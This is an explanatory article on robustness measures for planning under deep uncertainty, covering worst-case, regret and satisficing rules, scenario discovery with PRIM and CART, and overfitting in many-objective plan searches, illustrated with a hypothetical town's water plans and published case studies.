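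In *Robustness Metrics*, McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2018) consider info-gap unsuited to deep uncertainty because it explores only futures close to one expected future. They also object that it assumes uncertainty grows at the same rate for every input. Supporters reply that planners always have some best estimate and should want to know how wrong it can be. That is a good reason to calculate the info-gap radius, but a weak reason to choose between plans by it when the parties don't share an estimate.

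### How often the measures disagree

McPhail and colleagues tested how much the choice of measure matters. They used three cases: water supply in southern Adelaide, Australia, with 72 plans and 125 futures; releases from Lake Como in Italy, with 19 plans and 28 futures; and flood protection on an invented river resembling part of the Rhine delta, with 11 plans and 3,000 futures. They scored the plans with ten measures and counted how often each pair of measures ranked two plans in the same order.

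The Laplace and Savage rules agreed on at least 89% of pairs of plans in every case. The Laplace and Wald rules agreed on at least 90% in the Italian and Dutch cases but on only 41% in Adelaide. Many of the Adelaide plans had a reliability of zero in their worst future, so Wald's rule ranked them as equal. Any worst-case rule stops being useful if the ensemble includes a future bad enough to defeat every plan.

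Measures of how a plan's results are spread out agreed much less with the others. One that describes how tightly the results cluster agreed with most of the others on only about a tenth of the Adelaide pairs, which is unsurprising because a plan's results can be consistently poor.

The high figures are less reassuring than they look. Seventy-two plans make 2,556 pairs, so 95% agreement leaves about 130 pairs in a different order, and one of them could be the top two plans. All the plans also came from earlier optimisations, which had presumably removed the most cautious and most risky ones. McPhail and colleagues also left out of this comparison the domain criterion, the share of futures in which a plan succeeds, which RDM studies often report.

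Robustness measures disagree mainly when the ranking of plans changes from one future to another. Doss-Gollin's university lecture *Robustness & Deep Uncertainty* (2026) compares three dike heights under three amounts of sea-level rise. The low dike is much better than the high one if the sea rises little and much worse if it rises a lot, and six measures choose three different dikes. If one dike were best in every future, all six measures would choose it.

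That does not hold for every measure. Some combine the average with the variance, and McPhail and colleagues point out that variance treats good and bad surprises alike. A plan that scores 3, 5, 7 and 9 across four futures does better in each than a plan that always scores 2, but a rule that penalises variance heavily enough would rank the second plan higher.

Different robustness measures can agree. McPhail and colleagues cite work by Lempert and Collins in which expected utility, a precautionary rule and a regret-based version of RDM led to similar results. But they also cite several studies in which the measure changed the decision. Giuliani and Castelletti (2016), in *Is robustness really robust?*, simulated the operator of Lake Como, who has to balance irrigation against flooding, and found that performance varied considerably with the measure. Assuming the wrong attitude to risk generally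 made the system look worse than it was. They recommend treating the definition of robustness as another uncertain input. *How robust is a robust policy?*, a study of European energy policy, recommends using several measures and reporting average performance separately from the spread around it. Sangiorgio and Castelletti (2025), in *Solving the robustness puzzle*, add that analysts should choose the measure together with the optimisation method used to find the plans.

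McPhail and colleagues offer some guidance on choosing a measure. A satisficing measure suits a hard requirement, such as a city not running out of water or a project staying within a fixed budget. Regret suits a town worried about spending too much on infrastructure it won't need. The worse the consequences of failure, the more weight the bad futures should get. But people can disagree about which description fits their problem. The town, for example, has a hard requirement for water, worries about overspending and faces a possible disaster.

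### How bold plans get screened out

Thresholds are one way an analysis can work against ambitious plans without anyone having decided to be cautious. With a threshold of 3, the ambitious plan gets no more credit for scoring 14 than the cautious plan gets for scoring 4. If an agency sets its threshold near the level of service it already provides, plans that preserve that level will tend to win. Doss-Gollin repeats a related warning from 1977 that a design with a payoff of 2 in every future does well on Wald's rule and on any threshold up to 2, but may not be the best choice in any future.

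Worst-case rules are another cause, because the result may depend on whether analysts included one particular future. Without the shrinking town, Wald's rule would pick the middle plan, and Savage's would pick the ambitious one, whose highest regret would fall from 9 to 4. Analysts are right to add extreme futures when looking for a plan's weak points, but if they then score the plans by their worst results in the same ensemble, each harsher future is likely to favour plans that attempt less.

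A third problem arises when nobody scores the option of doing nothing. If the town does nothing, it will run short of water whenever it grows. But suppose a reviewer sees only the ambitious plan and has a rule against approving anything that might lose money. The reviewer will reject the plan because of the −6, and may think of that as the safe choice.

| Option | Rapid growth | Steady growth | Slow growth | Shrinking town |
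|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | −12 | −7 | −1 | 0 |
| Ambitious | 14 | 12 | 2 | −6 |

Doing nothing is worse than the ambitious plan in three of the four futures, and its worst result is twice as bad. Even Wald's pessimistic rule, which judges each plan only by its worst result, prefers the ambitious plan here. But doing nothing is sometimes harmless, and if it scored 0 in every future, Wald's rule would reject any plan that could lead to even a small loss, however large its possible gain.

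Leaving benefits unmeasured also counts against ambitious plans. If the analysts had left out the income from selling surplus water, the ambitious plan's two best scores might both have been 8 instead of 14 and 12. Its average would drop from 5.5 to 3, and it would go from first to last under the Laplace rule. The cautious plan's scores would not change, because it has no surplus to sell.

Some of this caution may be justified. If a loss of 6 would bankrupt the town, the town has good reason to reject the ambitious plan, whatever it earns in the other futures. The rule becomes a problem when planners use it to reject the plan without asking whether the town could bear the loss.

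### What protection costs

In *The Price of Robustness* (2004), a paper on optimisation with uncertain data, Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim used the title phrase for what planners give up in exchange for protection. They wanted to avoid the extreme caution of requiring a plan to work even if every uncertain quantity takes its worst value at once.

Suppose the town needs 1,000 units of water and can sign contracts with many small suppliers. Each supplier promises 10 units but may deliver anywhere from 8 to 12. The town needs 100 contracts if every supplier delivers 10 units, but 125 if every supplier delivers only 8, so full protection costs 25% more.

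Bertsimas and Sim's method lets the planner choose a number, Γ, of quantities that may go fully wrong together. The number of contracts, N, then has to satisfy

10N − 2Γ ≥ 1,000

With Γ at 40, the town needs 108 contracts. More than 40 suppliers might fall short, but others will probably deliver extra. If the suppliers' errors are independent of one another, and each is as likely to be over as under by any given amount, then

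chance of a shortage ≤ e^(−Γ²/2N)

For Γ = 40 and N = 108, that is about 0.0006, or one in 1,600. The town gets almost complete protection for 8% more, about a third of the extra cost of guarding against everything.

But the saving depends on the suppliers deviating independently, and a drought might hit them all at once. If they all deviated by the same amount, with any amount from 2 units under to 2 units over equally likely, 108 contracts would leave the town short about 31% of the time. The method needs only a small margin to protect against many small, unrelated problems, but RDM studies often deal with a few large ones that affect everything.

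The effect of choosing the cautious plan over the ambitious one also differs from one future to another. The town gives up 10 in rapid growth and 8 in steady growth, and gains 2 in slow growth and 9 if it shrinks. Those four numbers are more useful to a council than either plan's score, because they show how much caution helps or hurts in each future.

### A bold plan in stages

The planners could also redesign the ambitious plan to lose less, for example by building half the plant now and the rest only if demand grows. This is a simple adaptive plan. Building in stages costs a little more and delays some of the income. Suppose the staged plan scores 12, 10, 1 and −1. The four plans now compare as follows.

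| Plan | Lowest score (Wald) | Highest regret (Savage) | Average (Laplace) | Share of futures scoring at least 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 3 | 10 | 3.75 | 0% |
| Middle | 0 | 6 | 5.25 | 75% |
| Ambitious | −6 | 9 | 5.5 | 50% |
| Staged | −1 | 5 | 5.5 | 50% |

The staged plan has the lowest maximum regret, 5 against the middle plan's 6, and ties with the ambitious plan on average. It wins under Hurwicz's rule for any α between about 0.33 and 0.71. So a concern for robustness can favour bold plans that leave room to stop over modest ones. Regret is a good measure for finding such plans because it counts missed gains as well as losses.

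The cautious plan still ranks first under Wald's rule, and the middle plan still ranks first under the domain criterion with a threshold of 5. The staged plan cuts the worst loss from 6 to 1, but this doesn't improve its score on the domain criterion because both results miss the threshold.

The regret result also has a flaw, because it can depend on a plan nobody would choose. Suppose the council decides that it would never build the ambitious plan and removes it from the list. The best scores in the four futures are now 12, 10, 6 and 3. The middle plan's highest regret drops to 4 while the staged plan's stays at 5, so the middle plan wins, although neither plan has changed. A planner, human or AI, who wanted the staged plan approved could make it win by adding an extravagant plan to the list.

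### Good enough, or best?

Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, regard this dependence on the list as a reason not to use regret. They examine *robust satisficing*, the norm that people facing deep uncertainty should choose a plan that does acceptably across a wide range of possibilities. Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011), in *What Makes A Good Decision?*, had defended a similar norm over maximising expected utility, arguing that trying to maximise may be self-deceptive when probabilities are poorly known.

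RDM researchers sometimes say that their method only frames a decision and does not pick the best option. Mogensen and Thorstad acknowledge this but note that the same researchers recommend robustness and satisficing as criteria, usually counting an option as satisfactory if its regret is low. They find no explanation in that work of how low the regret must be.

The wish for robustness also doesn't explain why a plan should only have to be good enough, since it is possible to optimise robustly. The domain criterion that Martin Starr proposed in the 1960s, an ancestor of the version above, had no threshold. Starr considered every possible way of assigning probabilities to the futures, weighted these equally, and chose the plan that had the highest expected value under the largest share of them.

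Herbert Simon introduced the idea of satisficing with a particular person in mind, someone who examines options one at a time and stops at the first acceptable one to save effort. RDM compares plans side by side, so saving effort can't justify its threshold. The philosopher Michael Slote makes the stronger claim that people may rationally accept a good outcome even when they could have a better one without giving anything up. This looks odd for plans, because with a threshold of 3, a plan scoring 3 in every future would pass as often as the cautious plan, which is never worse and usually better. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest treating satisficing as only a necessary condition, so that a decision maker can still rule out a plan that another plan beats.

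Their own argument for satisficing comes from voting theory. They treat each admissible assignment of probabilities as a voter. Starr's rule works like an ordinary election in which everyone votes for one favourite, and robust satisficing works like *approval voting*, in which everyone votes for all the candidates they find acceptable. Suppose 60% of voters prefer a carbon tax with a subsidy and 40% prefer a tax alone. The combined policy wins, but if the ballot lists two versions of it, with a larger and a smaller subsidy, the 60% may split evenly and the tax alone will win with 40%. Under approval voting, most people who like one combined version will approve of the other too, so the split does no harm. This matters for plans because anyone can divide a plan into as many versions as they like.

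Approval voting has this advantage only if a candidate's acceptability doesn't depend on who else is running. A fixed threshold meets that condition but regret does not, as the staged plan's defeat showed. Lempert and colleagues defended regret because it helps decision makers choose plans that won't look foolish in hindsight compared with the alternatives. Mogensen and Thorstad think it is much more important to keep irrelevant alternatives from affecting the choice. They add that some disasters are bad in absolute terms. A runaway greenhouse effect would be a catastrophe even if nothing could have prevented it, in which case no plan would have high regret.

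This is a strong case against relying on regret alone, but a fixed threshold brings back the problem of timid plans. Using two thresholds might help. The town could require that a plan never score below −2, then choose the one that reaches 10 in the most futures. The ambitious plan scores below −2 in at least one future, and the cautious and middle plans never reach 10, so the town would choose the staged plan, which reaches 10 in two of the four futures. Adding or removing other plans doesn't change how any plan scores on either test. The town still has to justify its thresholds, since a minimum of 0 would exclude the staged plan, and it should probably choose them before it sees the results.

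Mogensen and Thorstad do not claim to have settled the matter. Approval voting may be better than voting for one favourite, but other voting methods that need no threshold might be better still. They consider that possibility the strongest obstacle to justifying satisficing.

### Hidden probabilities

Robustness measures are meant to help when people can't agree on probabilities, but some of them seem to contain probabilities anyway. The Laplace rule, for example, explicitly gives every future equal probability. If analysts split slow growth into two nearly identical futures, that outcome counts twice, and the rule's choice changes from the ambitious plan to the middle one, by 5.4 to 4.8.

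The domain criterion does the same thing less visibly. If a plan gets 1 point for each sampled future in which it passes and 0 for each in which it fails, its average score is the share of futures in which it passes. That average is also the plan's expected utility for someone who thinks all the sampled futures are equally likely and cares only about passing. The score therefore depends on the ranges that analysts sample, as with the town's rainfall in the previous section.

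RDM analysts can test a plan against a range of probabilities instead of treating futures as equally likely. Suppose that, given the evidence, the chance that the town will shrink could be anywhere from 20% to 60%, and the three kinds of growth are equally likely otherwise. The plan with the highest expected score then depends on that chance as follows.

| Chance that the town shrinks | Best plan on average |
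|---|---|
| Below 25% | Ambitious |
| 25% to 40% | Staged |
| 40% to 50% | Middle |
| Above 50% | Cautious |

Philosophers have proposed several rules for this situation, and Mogensen and Thorstad criticise them for giving a few probabilities too much influence. One rule permits any plan that is best under at least one admissible probability, which here permits all four. Another permits only plans that are best under every admissible probability, which permits none. A version of Hurwicz's rule uses only the most and least favourable probabilities. Robust satisficing seems more sensible because it judges plans by how much of the range they do acceptably in.

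But "how much of the range" requires a way to measure the range. If the town gives every value from 20% to 60% equal weight, and treats each weight as the probability that the value is correct, the values average to a 40% chance of shrinking. The town then has a single probability and could have maximised expected value instead. Savage raised this objection to probabilities about probabilities.

Mogensen and Thorstad offer a possible answer. On one view of belief, incomplete evidence calls for an equally incomplete opinion, which the whole range represents, and no single value in the range is correct. The weights then measure the size of parts of the range. They are not probabilities, because there is no correct value for them to be probabilities about. Mogensen and Thorstad aren't sure how many people this will persuade, and they point out that writers on deep uncertainty often call the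 probabilities "unknown", which suggests that there is a correct value to know. The answer also doesn't work for the many RDM analyses that count futures, because exactly one future will happen.

Doss-Gollin describes a more practical response that he and Klaus Keller proposed in 2023, which is to state the assumed probability distributions openly, calculate a plan's performance under several of them, and call the plan robust only if it performs well across them. The table of chances above does much of this for the town. The Laplace rule implicitly set the chance of shrinking at 25%, where the ambitious and staged plans tie. A council that can agree only that the chance is between 25% and 40% can still choose the staged plan.

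## Finding the conditions in which a plan fails

A robustness score shows how well a plan does across the ensemble, but to repair the plan, a council also needs to know which conditions make it fail. With 15 uncertain inputs and hundreds of failures, nobody can see the pattern by reading a list of runs. Groves and Lempert (2007), in *A New Analytic Method for Finding Policy-Relevant Scenarios*, introduced scenario discovery with a study of California's water planning. In this method, analysts mark each run as a pass or a failure. An algorithm then looks for a few simple limits on the inputs, such as "rainfall down by more than 12% and imports above twice today's price", that include most of the failures and few of the passes.

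Analysts call such a set of limits a *box* because limits on two inputs form a rectangle on a chart. In RDM, each box is a scenario.

### Coverage and density

Analysts judge a box by three qualities. Two have exact definitions:

coverage = failures inside the box / all failures

density = failures inside the box / all runs inside the box

The third, *interpretability*, has no agreed formula. *Evaluating rule induction algorithms for scenario discovery* (Ter Horst, Steinmann and Kwakkel, 2026) lists several proxies, such as the number of inputs that a box restricts and the number of boxes. It cites advice to use at most three or four boxes, with two or three uncertainties in each. Boxes that meet this standard may still be hard for people to understand.

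Suppose the town runs its plan in 1,000 futures and it fails in 200. The algorithm finds a box that holds 160 runs, 120 of them failures. Coverage is 120/200, or 60%, and density is 120/160, or 75%.

The other 80 failures are among the 840 runs outside the box, so the plan fails in 9.5% of the futures that the description leaves out. If the planner fixes every failure in the box and changes nothing else, the plan will still fail in 8% of the ensemble. A reviewer who approves the plan because the conditions in the box look unlikely is accepting these other failures without an explanation for them.

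Coverage also counts all failures equally. The 80 failures might be futures in which the town misses its target by a day, or they might include the worst disasters in the ensemble. The reviewer should ask how bad they are, then ask for a second search among the 840 runs. The 40 passes inside the box are also worth examining, because the planner may be able to build whatever made the plan succeed in those futures into the plan itself.

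### Peeling

Most analysts find boxes with the *Patient Rule Induction Method* (PRIM), which the statisticians Jerome Friedman and Nicholas Fisher published in 1999.

1. Start with a box around all the runs.
2. For each input, consider removing a thin slice at either end of its range, for example the 5% of runs with the most rain or the 5% with the least.
3. Remove the slice that leaves the highest share of failures among the remaining runs.
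4. Repeat until the box reaches a minimum size, often 5% of all runs.
5. Try adding thin slices back, in case an earlier cut went too far. This is known as *pasting*.
6. Compare the boxes produced along the way and choose one.

In the town's first round, the wettest 50 runs might contain 2 failures and the 50 with the cheapest imports might contain 5. Dropping the wettest runs leaves 198 failures in 950 runs, or 20.8%, while dropping those with the cheapest imports leaves 20.5%, so the method drops the wettest. Removing 5% of the remaining runs each time, it takes about 36 cuts to get from 1,000 runs to 160. The method is called "patient" because a poor early cut does little harm and later cuts can make up for it.

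As the box shrinks, density usually rises and coverage can only fall. The analyst plots one against the other to get a *trade-off curve* and chooses a box from it. An analyst looking for a warning sign might accept lower density to catch more failures, while one trying to understand a cause might prefer a small box in which the plan fails in nearly every run. To find another box, the analyst repeats the search on the runs outside the first.

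PRIM optimizes only density as it searches. Kwakkel (2018), in *A generalized many objective optimization approach for scenario discovery*, notes that analysts consider coverage and interpretability only afterwards, when they choose a box from the resulting curve. PRIM may therefore miss a better box.

### The 25-by-25 target

The best-known test case is a proposal for the United States to get 25% of its electricity and motor fuel from renewable sources by 2025. *Managing Risks of Aggressive Policies to Promote Technology Transitions* (Lempert, 2008) describes RAND's simulator, which balanced supply and demand in the two markets in 2025. The markets were linked because both would use the same biomass (crops and other plant material). The US Energy Information Administration had estimated that the target would add $68 billion to a baseline of $496 billion in motor fuel spending. RAND instead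 varied the assumptions about costs, supplies and consumers, many of which concerned technologies not yet sold commercially.

In their 2010 paper *Thinking inside the box*, Ben Bryant and Robert Lempert took 882 runs that varied nine inputs and counted the costliest tenth, 89 runs, as failures. The software tutorial EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python* repeats their analysis on the original data, with small numerical differences. The simplest good box has three limits:

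- The country has less than about 756 million tons of cheap biomass (the range was 450 million to 1 billion).
- Biomass beyond the cheap supply costs more than $150 a ton (the range was $90 to $200).
- Drivers cut their fuel use by less than about 4.2% when the price rises by 10% (the range was 2% to 8%).

Together these conditions make sense as a cause because cheap biomass runs out, more of it is expensive, and drivers keep buying fuel anyway. They also point to possible fixes. RAND considered counting energy efficiency toward the target, lifting the limit on corn ethanol, and adding a "safety valve". It noted that a lower target could save a lot of money but also reduce the benefits.

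The tutorial also ran an alternative algorithm, *classification and regression trees* (CART). CART divides the runs with a series of yes-or-no questions, each time choosing the split that leaves the groups least mixed. The usual measure is *Gini impurity*, 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of failures in a group. It is zero when every run in a group has the same result.

| Box | Runs | High-cost runs | Coverage | Density | Inputs restricted |
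|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All runs | 882 | 89 | 100% | 10% | 0 |
| PRIM, three limits | 95 | 68 | 76% | 72% | 3 |
| PRIM, four limits | 87 | 67 | 75% | 77% | 4 |
| PRIM, smallest box | 45 | 45 | 51% | 100% | 6 |
| CART, best group | 84 | 54 | 61% | 64% | 2 |
| CART, best two groups | 130 | 74 | 83% | 57% | 2 each |

None of the eight groups CART produced restricts the supply of cheap biomass. The analysts had required each group to hold at least 5% of the runs, about 44, so the tree could not divide its best group of 84 runs any further. A reader of the tree would learn about drivers and the price of extra biomass but might overlook the supply of cheap biomass. PRIM's box does limit that supply, and the limit is very unlikely to be due to chance.

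The fourth limit in PRIM's larger description is a biofuel production cost above about $73, which excludes little of the $67 to $134 range. Limits like this are why analysts test each one. One of their two tests repeats the search on random parts of the data and counts how often each input turns up. Production cost appeared in 90% of the repeats, both in the rerun and in the original paper. Lempert (2016), in *Modeling Uncertainty in IAV*, reproduces a page of that paper.

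The other test checks whether chance could explain the improvement. Without the fourth limit, 71.6% of the runs in the box fail. With it, 67 of 87 fail. If each of those 87 runs had a 71.6% chance of failing, 67 or more would fail about 16% of the time, so the extra limit may have added nothing. The original paper put the figure at 19%. The tutorial dropped the limit, which raised coverage by one percentage point and lowered density by five.

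The two tests give conflicting results because PRIM can reliably choose an input that helps only slightly. The second test also favors PRIM because PRIM had already picked the cut being tested as the best of many it tried on the same runs.

In the tutorial, the analysts then looked for a second box among the 21 failures outside the first. The best candidate scored 0.35, below the 0.8 they had required. These failures are 2.7% of the runs outside the first box, and no simple condition explains them.

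### Tilted boundaries

For many plans, the boundary between success and failure is diagonal, and a box can only approximate it because a box limits each variable separately. Suppose the town's plan fails whenever the drop in rainfall and the rise in demand add up to more than 25%, and analysts sample each evenly from 0 to 25%. Half the futures fail. A box that requires both changes to exceed 12.5% contains only failures but covers just half of them. If it requires both to exceed 7.5%, it has 82% coverage and 84% density. No box reaches 100% on both measures, but the condition "the two add up to more than 25%" does.

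One remedy uses principal component analysis to rotate the space of inputs before PRIM starts, so that the sides of the box follow the main directions in the data. However, each limit then applies to a mixture of all the inputs, and one rotation cannot suit boundaries that tilt differently in different places. A newer family of trees tilts each split separately. Ter Horst and colleagues give an example of a resulting rule: 0.6 × economic growth − 0.4 × fuel price + 1.2 × investment risk must be at most 2.5. A council could not easily judge whether this condition was plausible.

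Ter Horst and colleagues tested whether tilted splits were worth the extra effort. They made two artificial failure regions, a rectangle rotated 45 degrees and a barbell, blurred the edges to imitate real simulators, and sampled 10,000 points from each. They compared PRIM and CART with HHCART(D), the most promising of six tree methods that can make tilted splits.

| Shape | Algorithm | Regions | Coverage | Density |
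|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangle | PRIM | 1 | 79% | 80% |
| Rectangle | CART | 3 | 70% | 86% |
| Rectangle | HHCART(D) | 2 | 80% | 84% |
| Barbell | PRIM | 2 | 68% | 93% |
| Barbell | CART | 4 | 77% | 90% |
| Barbell | HHCART(D) | 1 | 88% | 79% |

They conclude that PRIM is still the algorithm of choice. HHCART(D) never found the four straight lines that would have described the rectangle, because it plans each split separately and considers only a few directions for each. The single region it found for the barbell needed four tilted limits.

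I think the conclusion is fair for reports that people have to read, but the evidence is thin.

The researchers picked PRIM's boxes by hand. Both shapes had only two inputs, and the researchers did not compare the three algorithms on problems with many inputs.

### Boxes that move

PRIM fits the limits of its box to the model runs it is given, so a different sample of futures can give a different box. In *Improving scenario discovery by bagging random boxes*, Kwakkel and Cunningham (2016) attribute part of this problem to PRIM's step-by-step search, which can stop at a box that no single cut improves even though a better one exists elsewhere.

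Chance can also determine which failure region PRIM finds. Suppose the town's ambitious plan fails when rainfall is low and demand is high, because the taps run dry, and also when rainfall is high and demand is low, because nobody buys the surplus water. If each combination covers a quarter of the futures, half the runs fail, and so do about half the runs in any range of rainfall or demand alone. PRIM will probably end up in one of the two regions, but no first cut is really better than another, so random variation in the sample will determine which.

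Kwakkel and Cunningham improve on PRIM by running it many times, each time on randomly chosen inputs, and combining the results. In three published cases, their version held up better on new data than ordinary PRIM did.

To get more information from computationally intensive simulators, *Scenario Discovery via Rule Extraction* (Arzamasov, 2019) trains a statistical model on the existing runs, uses it to label many more points, and gives those points to PRIM. This cut the number of simulator runs needed by 75% on average. The extra labels are predictions, so if the original runs missed a region where the plan fails, the statistical model will probably miss it too.

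Torres Lahoz and colleagues choose each new run from inside the current box or along its edges, then refit the box. This should locate the edges of a known box more precisely, but it does little to find boxes that haven't been identified yet. The added runs also cluster in one part of the space, so analysts should calculate coverage from the original, evenly spread sample.

A reviewer can test a box without any of these refinements by running 200 new futures inside its limits and counting the failures. If the box's true density is 75%, the count will usually fall between about 138 and 162. A much lower count means PRIM fitted the box to chance patterns in the first sample.

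### Failures too scattered for a box

Some plans fail for many unrelated reasons. Suppose the town's 200 failures come from ten separate causes, each producing 20 failures in its own small region. With a minimum size of 5%, a box must hold at least 50 runs, so a box around one region can't have a density above 40%. The analyst may find no acceptable box and wrongly conclude that the failures have no pattern.

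Lowering the minimum box size lets PRIM find smaller regions, but boxes with only a few runs are more likely to arise by chance. Ten boxes would also far exceed the recommended three or four. With that many, the planner may do better to add general protection, such as spare capacity, than to fix each weakness separately. The reviewer should at least see the low coverage figure, because a clear description of one cause can easily be mistaken for a description of the whole problem.

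### What counts as a failure

The results of scenario discovery depend on the threshold that defines failure. Bryant and Lempert count the costliest 10% of runs as failures, so the policy they test fails in a tenth of the futures by definition. A cheaper version of the policy would fail just as often if analysts applied the same rule to its runs. This relative threshold is reasonable for finding out what drives high costs, but a reviewer who wants to know whether a plan is acceptable needs a fixed limit.

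A fixed limit can also be arbitrary, and like any threshold it doesn't measure how far a run misses it. If the town calls a run a failure when the reservoir drops below 20% of capacity, analysts should repeat the search with limits of 15% and 25%. If the same inputs restrict the box each time, the choice of limit matters little.

A single figure also doesn't show how a run unfolds. Two futures may end with the same total shortage even if the reservoir declined over 20 years in one and collapsed in a single summer in the other. The town could respond to the decline as it happened, but it would have to prepare for the collapse beforehand. Steinmann, Auping and Kwakkel (2020), in *Behavior-based scenario discovery using time series clustering*, group runs by how they change over time and then look for the inputs that produce each group. This method needs no pass mark, but someone still has to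 decide how many groups to use and which of them are bad.

### Inputs that move together

Scenario discovery finds conditions that accompany failure but may not cause it. If drought makes imported water expensive in the town's simulator, drought and import price rise together across the ensemble. PRIM can then separate the failures by cutting on either input, and which one it uses may depend on a few runs. Suppose it cuts on price and finds that the plan fails when imports cost more than twice today's price. If the council then signs a long contract at a fixed price, the plan will still fail when drought empties the reservoir.

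Some pairs of inputs can't be separated even in principle. Lempert's 2016 slides describe an analysis of the Colorado River with 24,000 futures, in which the two main conditions for failure were the average flow over fifty years and the flow in the driest eight-year period. The dry eight years are part of the fifty, so a very dry spell lowers the average. A box with limits on both may include combinations that occur in hardly any of the simulations.

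Statistics for ranking inputs have the same difficulty. Kozlova, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), in *Multichoice Modeling*, use a measure that accepts dependent inputs. An input's score is the share of variation associated with it alone, plus half of what each of its pairings with another input contributes beyond their separate effects. If drought and import prices moved in perfect step and each accounted for a share S, the pair together would also account for only S. The pairing term would be S − 2S = −S, and each input would score S − S/2 = S/2, regardless of which one caused the plan to fail.

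Analysts can separate the effects of drought and import prices by rerunning the failures in the simulator with the same drought but with import prices held at today's level. If water still runs out, a price contract will not help.

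## Plans that overfit the futures they were tested on

Scenario discovery shows a council where its plan fails, and someone then has to write a better plan. An engineer might try ten repairs, while a computer can run hundreds of thousands through the simulator and may find plans that no engineer would have thought of. It also finds plans that do well only in the futures used in the search, a problem statisticians call *overfitting*.

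### How a computer searches for plans

RDM originally started from a list of plans that people wrote, which is hard to do when a decision has many conflicting goals. *Many objective robust decision making for complex environmental systems undergoing change* (Kasprzyk, Nataraj and colleagues, 2013) replaced the list with a search by an *evolutionary algorithm*, which breeds plans the way Robalino and Lempert's genetic algorithm bred futures. Analysts call this version *many-objective RDM*.

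When planners compare plans on several measures of performance, one plan *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The plans that no other plan dominates form the *Pareto set*. Suppose the town compares four plans by cost and by days of water shortage per decade.

| Plan | Cost | Days of shortage |
|---|---|---|
| P | $40 million | 12 |
| Q | $60 million | 5 |
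| R | $75 million | 6 |
| S | $90 million | 1 |

Q dominates R because it is cheaper and leaves fewer days of shortage. P, Q and S form the Pareto set, and the council has to choose among them.

The algorithm can only change numbers, so analysts must write plans as numbers. A fixed plan might list how much water to buy in each of the next 50 years. A *control rule* is shorter and responds to events, for example "when the reservoir is less than x% full, cut deliveries by y%". Searching for the best x and y is called *direct policy search*.

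Many-objective RDM tests its Pareto set across a large ensemble of futures, but the search that produces the set uses a single reference future, as Eker and Kwakkel (2017) point out in *Including robustness considerations in the search phase of Many-Objective Robust Decision Making*. The search may therefore discard a plan that is slightly worse in that future but much better in the others. Searching over many futures avoids this, but makes the winning plan's score on those futures unreliable.

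### Why the winner disappoints

Suppose the computer produces 1,000 plans for the town and runs each through 100 random futures. In truth, every plan would pass in 80% of all possible futures. The share of passes in a sample of 100 has a standard error of

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points.

If the plans' errors are independent, the luckiest of the 1,000 will land about 3.2 standard errors above the average, for an apparent pass share of about 93% using the bell curve, or about 92% using an exact calculation for counts of passes. That plan will pass in 80% of new futures, like all the others.

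Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, named this effect and showed that it occurs even when every estimate is unbiased. In their smallest example, quoted on the Effective Altruism Forum page *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth 0 and each estimate has a standard error of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so anyone who picks that option and believes its estimate should expect to be disappointed by 0.85.

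Smith and Winkler confirmed in 2007, when they corrected the paper's figures, that the disappointment shrinks when the options differ in true quality. This happens because the best option then tends to rank first on merit. An evolutionary search has the opposite effect. As it discards poor plans, the remaining ones become more alike in true quality, so their ranking depends more on luck.

### One ensemble for every plan

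The calculation assumed independent errors, as if each plan were tested on its own 100 futures. Analysts usually run all the plans through the same futures, so the errors are correlated. If 20 of the 100 futures are so dry that every plan fails, and every plan passes in the other 80, all the plans score 80% and none can win by luck.

Between these extremes, the winner's average lead is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two plans. With ρ at 0.75, the lead halves, and the winner appears to pass in about 86.5% of futures instead of 93%.

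A shared ensemble therefore makes comparisons between plans fairer, but it also gives all of them a common error. If the sample happens to contain 15 very dry futures where 20 would be typical, every plan gains five points, and comparing the plans can't reveal this.

A search that uses earlier scores to choose its next changes can also inflate a plan's score on a fixed ensemble far more than luck alone. Suppose the town's plan has 12 minor details, such as which of two wells to pump first. None of them affects the plan's overall success rate, because switching any one rescues the plan in 2% of all futures and ruins it in another 2%. In the fixed set of 100 futures, switching a detail changes about four results, and the gains and losses often don't cancel. A search that tries each switch and keeps the ones that raise the score will gain about 0.75 percentage points per detail. After 13 tests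 on the ensemble, the plan's score has risen from 80% to about 89%, but its score on new futures is still 80%.

### What happened when researchers re-tested

Bartholomew and Kwakkel (2020), in *On considering robustness in the search phase of Robust Decision Making*, compared three ways of searching for plans on the lake problem, in which a town earns money by polluting a lake that can tip into permanent damage. Many-objective RDM searched in one reference future. A *multi-scenario* version also searched separately in four more futures, chosen because the plans from the initial search had failed there. *Many-objective robust optimisation* scored each plan by the share of 50 futures in which it met a set of thresholds, using the same 50 futures, drawn once, throughout the search. The researchers then re-tested the plans from all three searches on the same 10,000 futures.

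They repeated this for three kinds of plan: a fixed schedule of pollution, a rule that resets it every ten years, and a rule that resets it every year. The table totals the results for all three. Its third column covers the plans that no plan from any search dominated on the re-test.

| Search | Futures used in the search | Plans still undominated | Model runs for a fixed schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
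| Many-objective RDM | 1 | 9 of 248 | 500,000 |
| Multi-scenario | 5, one at a time | 109 of 613 | 2.5 million |
| Robust optimisation | 50 together | 35 of 35 | 15 million |

Very few of the plans tuned to one future survived, while every plan from the 50-future search did. But survival depends on how plans compare with one another, so a search can compare them correctly and still overstate how often each one passes.

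The rules that reset pollution every ten years showed a bias of this kind. On the re-test, plans from the 50-future search met the income threshold more often than the multi-scenario plans did, but protected the lake less reliably. Bartholomew and Kwakkel think the 50 futures probably pushed the search towards exploiting the lake more aggressively. This is plausible because a pass share of 80% has a standard error of nearly 6 percentage points when measured on 50 futures, compared with 0.4 on 10,000. They did not repeat the search with a different set of 50 futures.

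Bartholomew and Kwakkel generally prefer the multi-scenario search, because it needs much less computation and its plans still do well in individual futures. The search has its own bias towards the futures in which earlier plans failed. This did little harm in the lake problem, where every plan failed under much the same conditions, but they doubt that this holds for other infrastructure.

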